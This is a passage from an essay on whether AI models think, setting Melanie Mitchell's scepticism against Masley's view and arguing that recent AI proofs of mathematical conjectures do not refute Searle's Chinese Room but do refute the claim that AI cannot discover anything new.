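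In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes the opposite view. She says that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do, and she wants better ways to measure what it does. The two views are partly compatible, because Masley doesn't claim that models have minds like ours.

Models have become far more capable since Searle wrote. Keller and Eisenmann note that models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and in 2026 AI models proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These achievements don't refute Searle's argument, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. With enough time and paper, the man could work through the same program and produce a correct proof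 that he couldn't read.

The proofs do refute the claim that AI can't discover anything new, which Masley complains many people infer from "AI can't really think." Searle's argument never supported that inference. Anyone who still denies that these models understand mathematics has to accept that a system can make major discoveries in it without understanding it.
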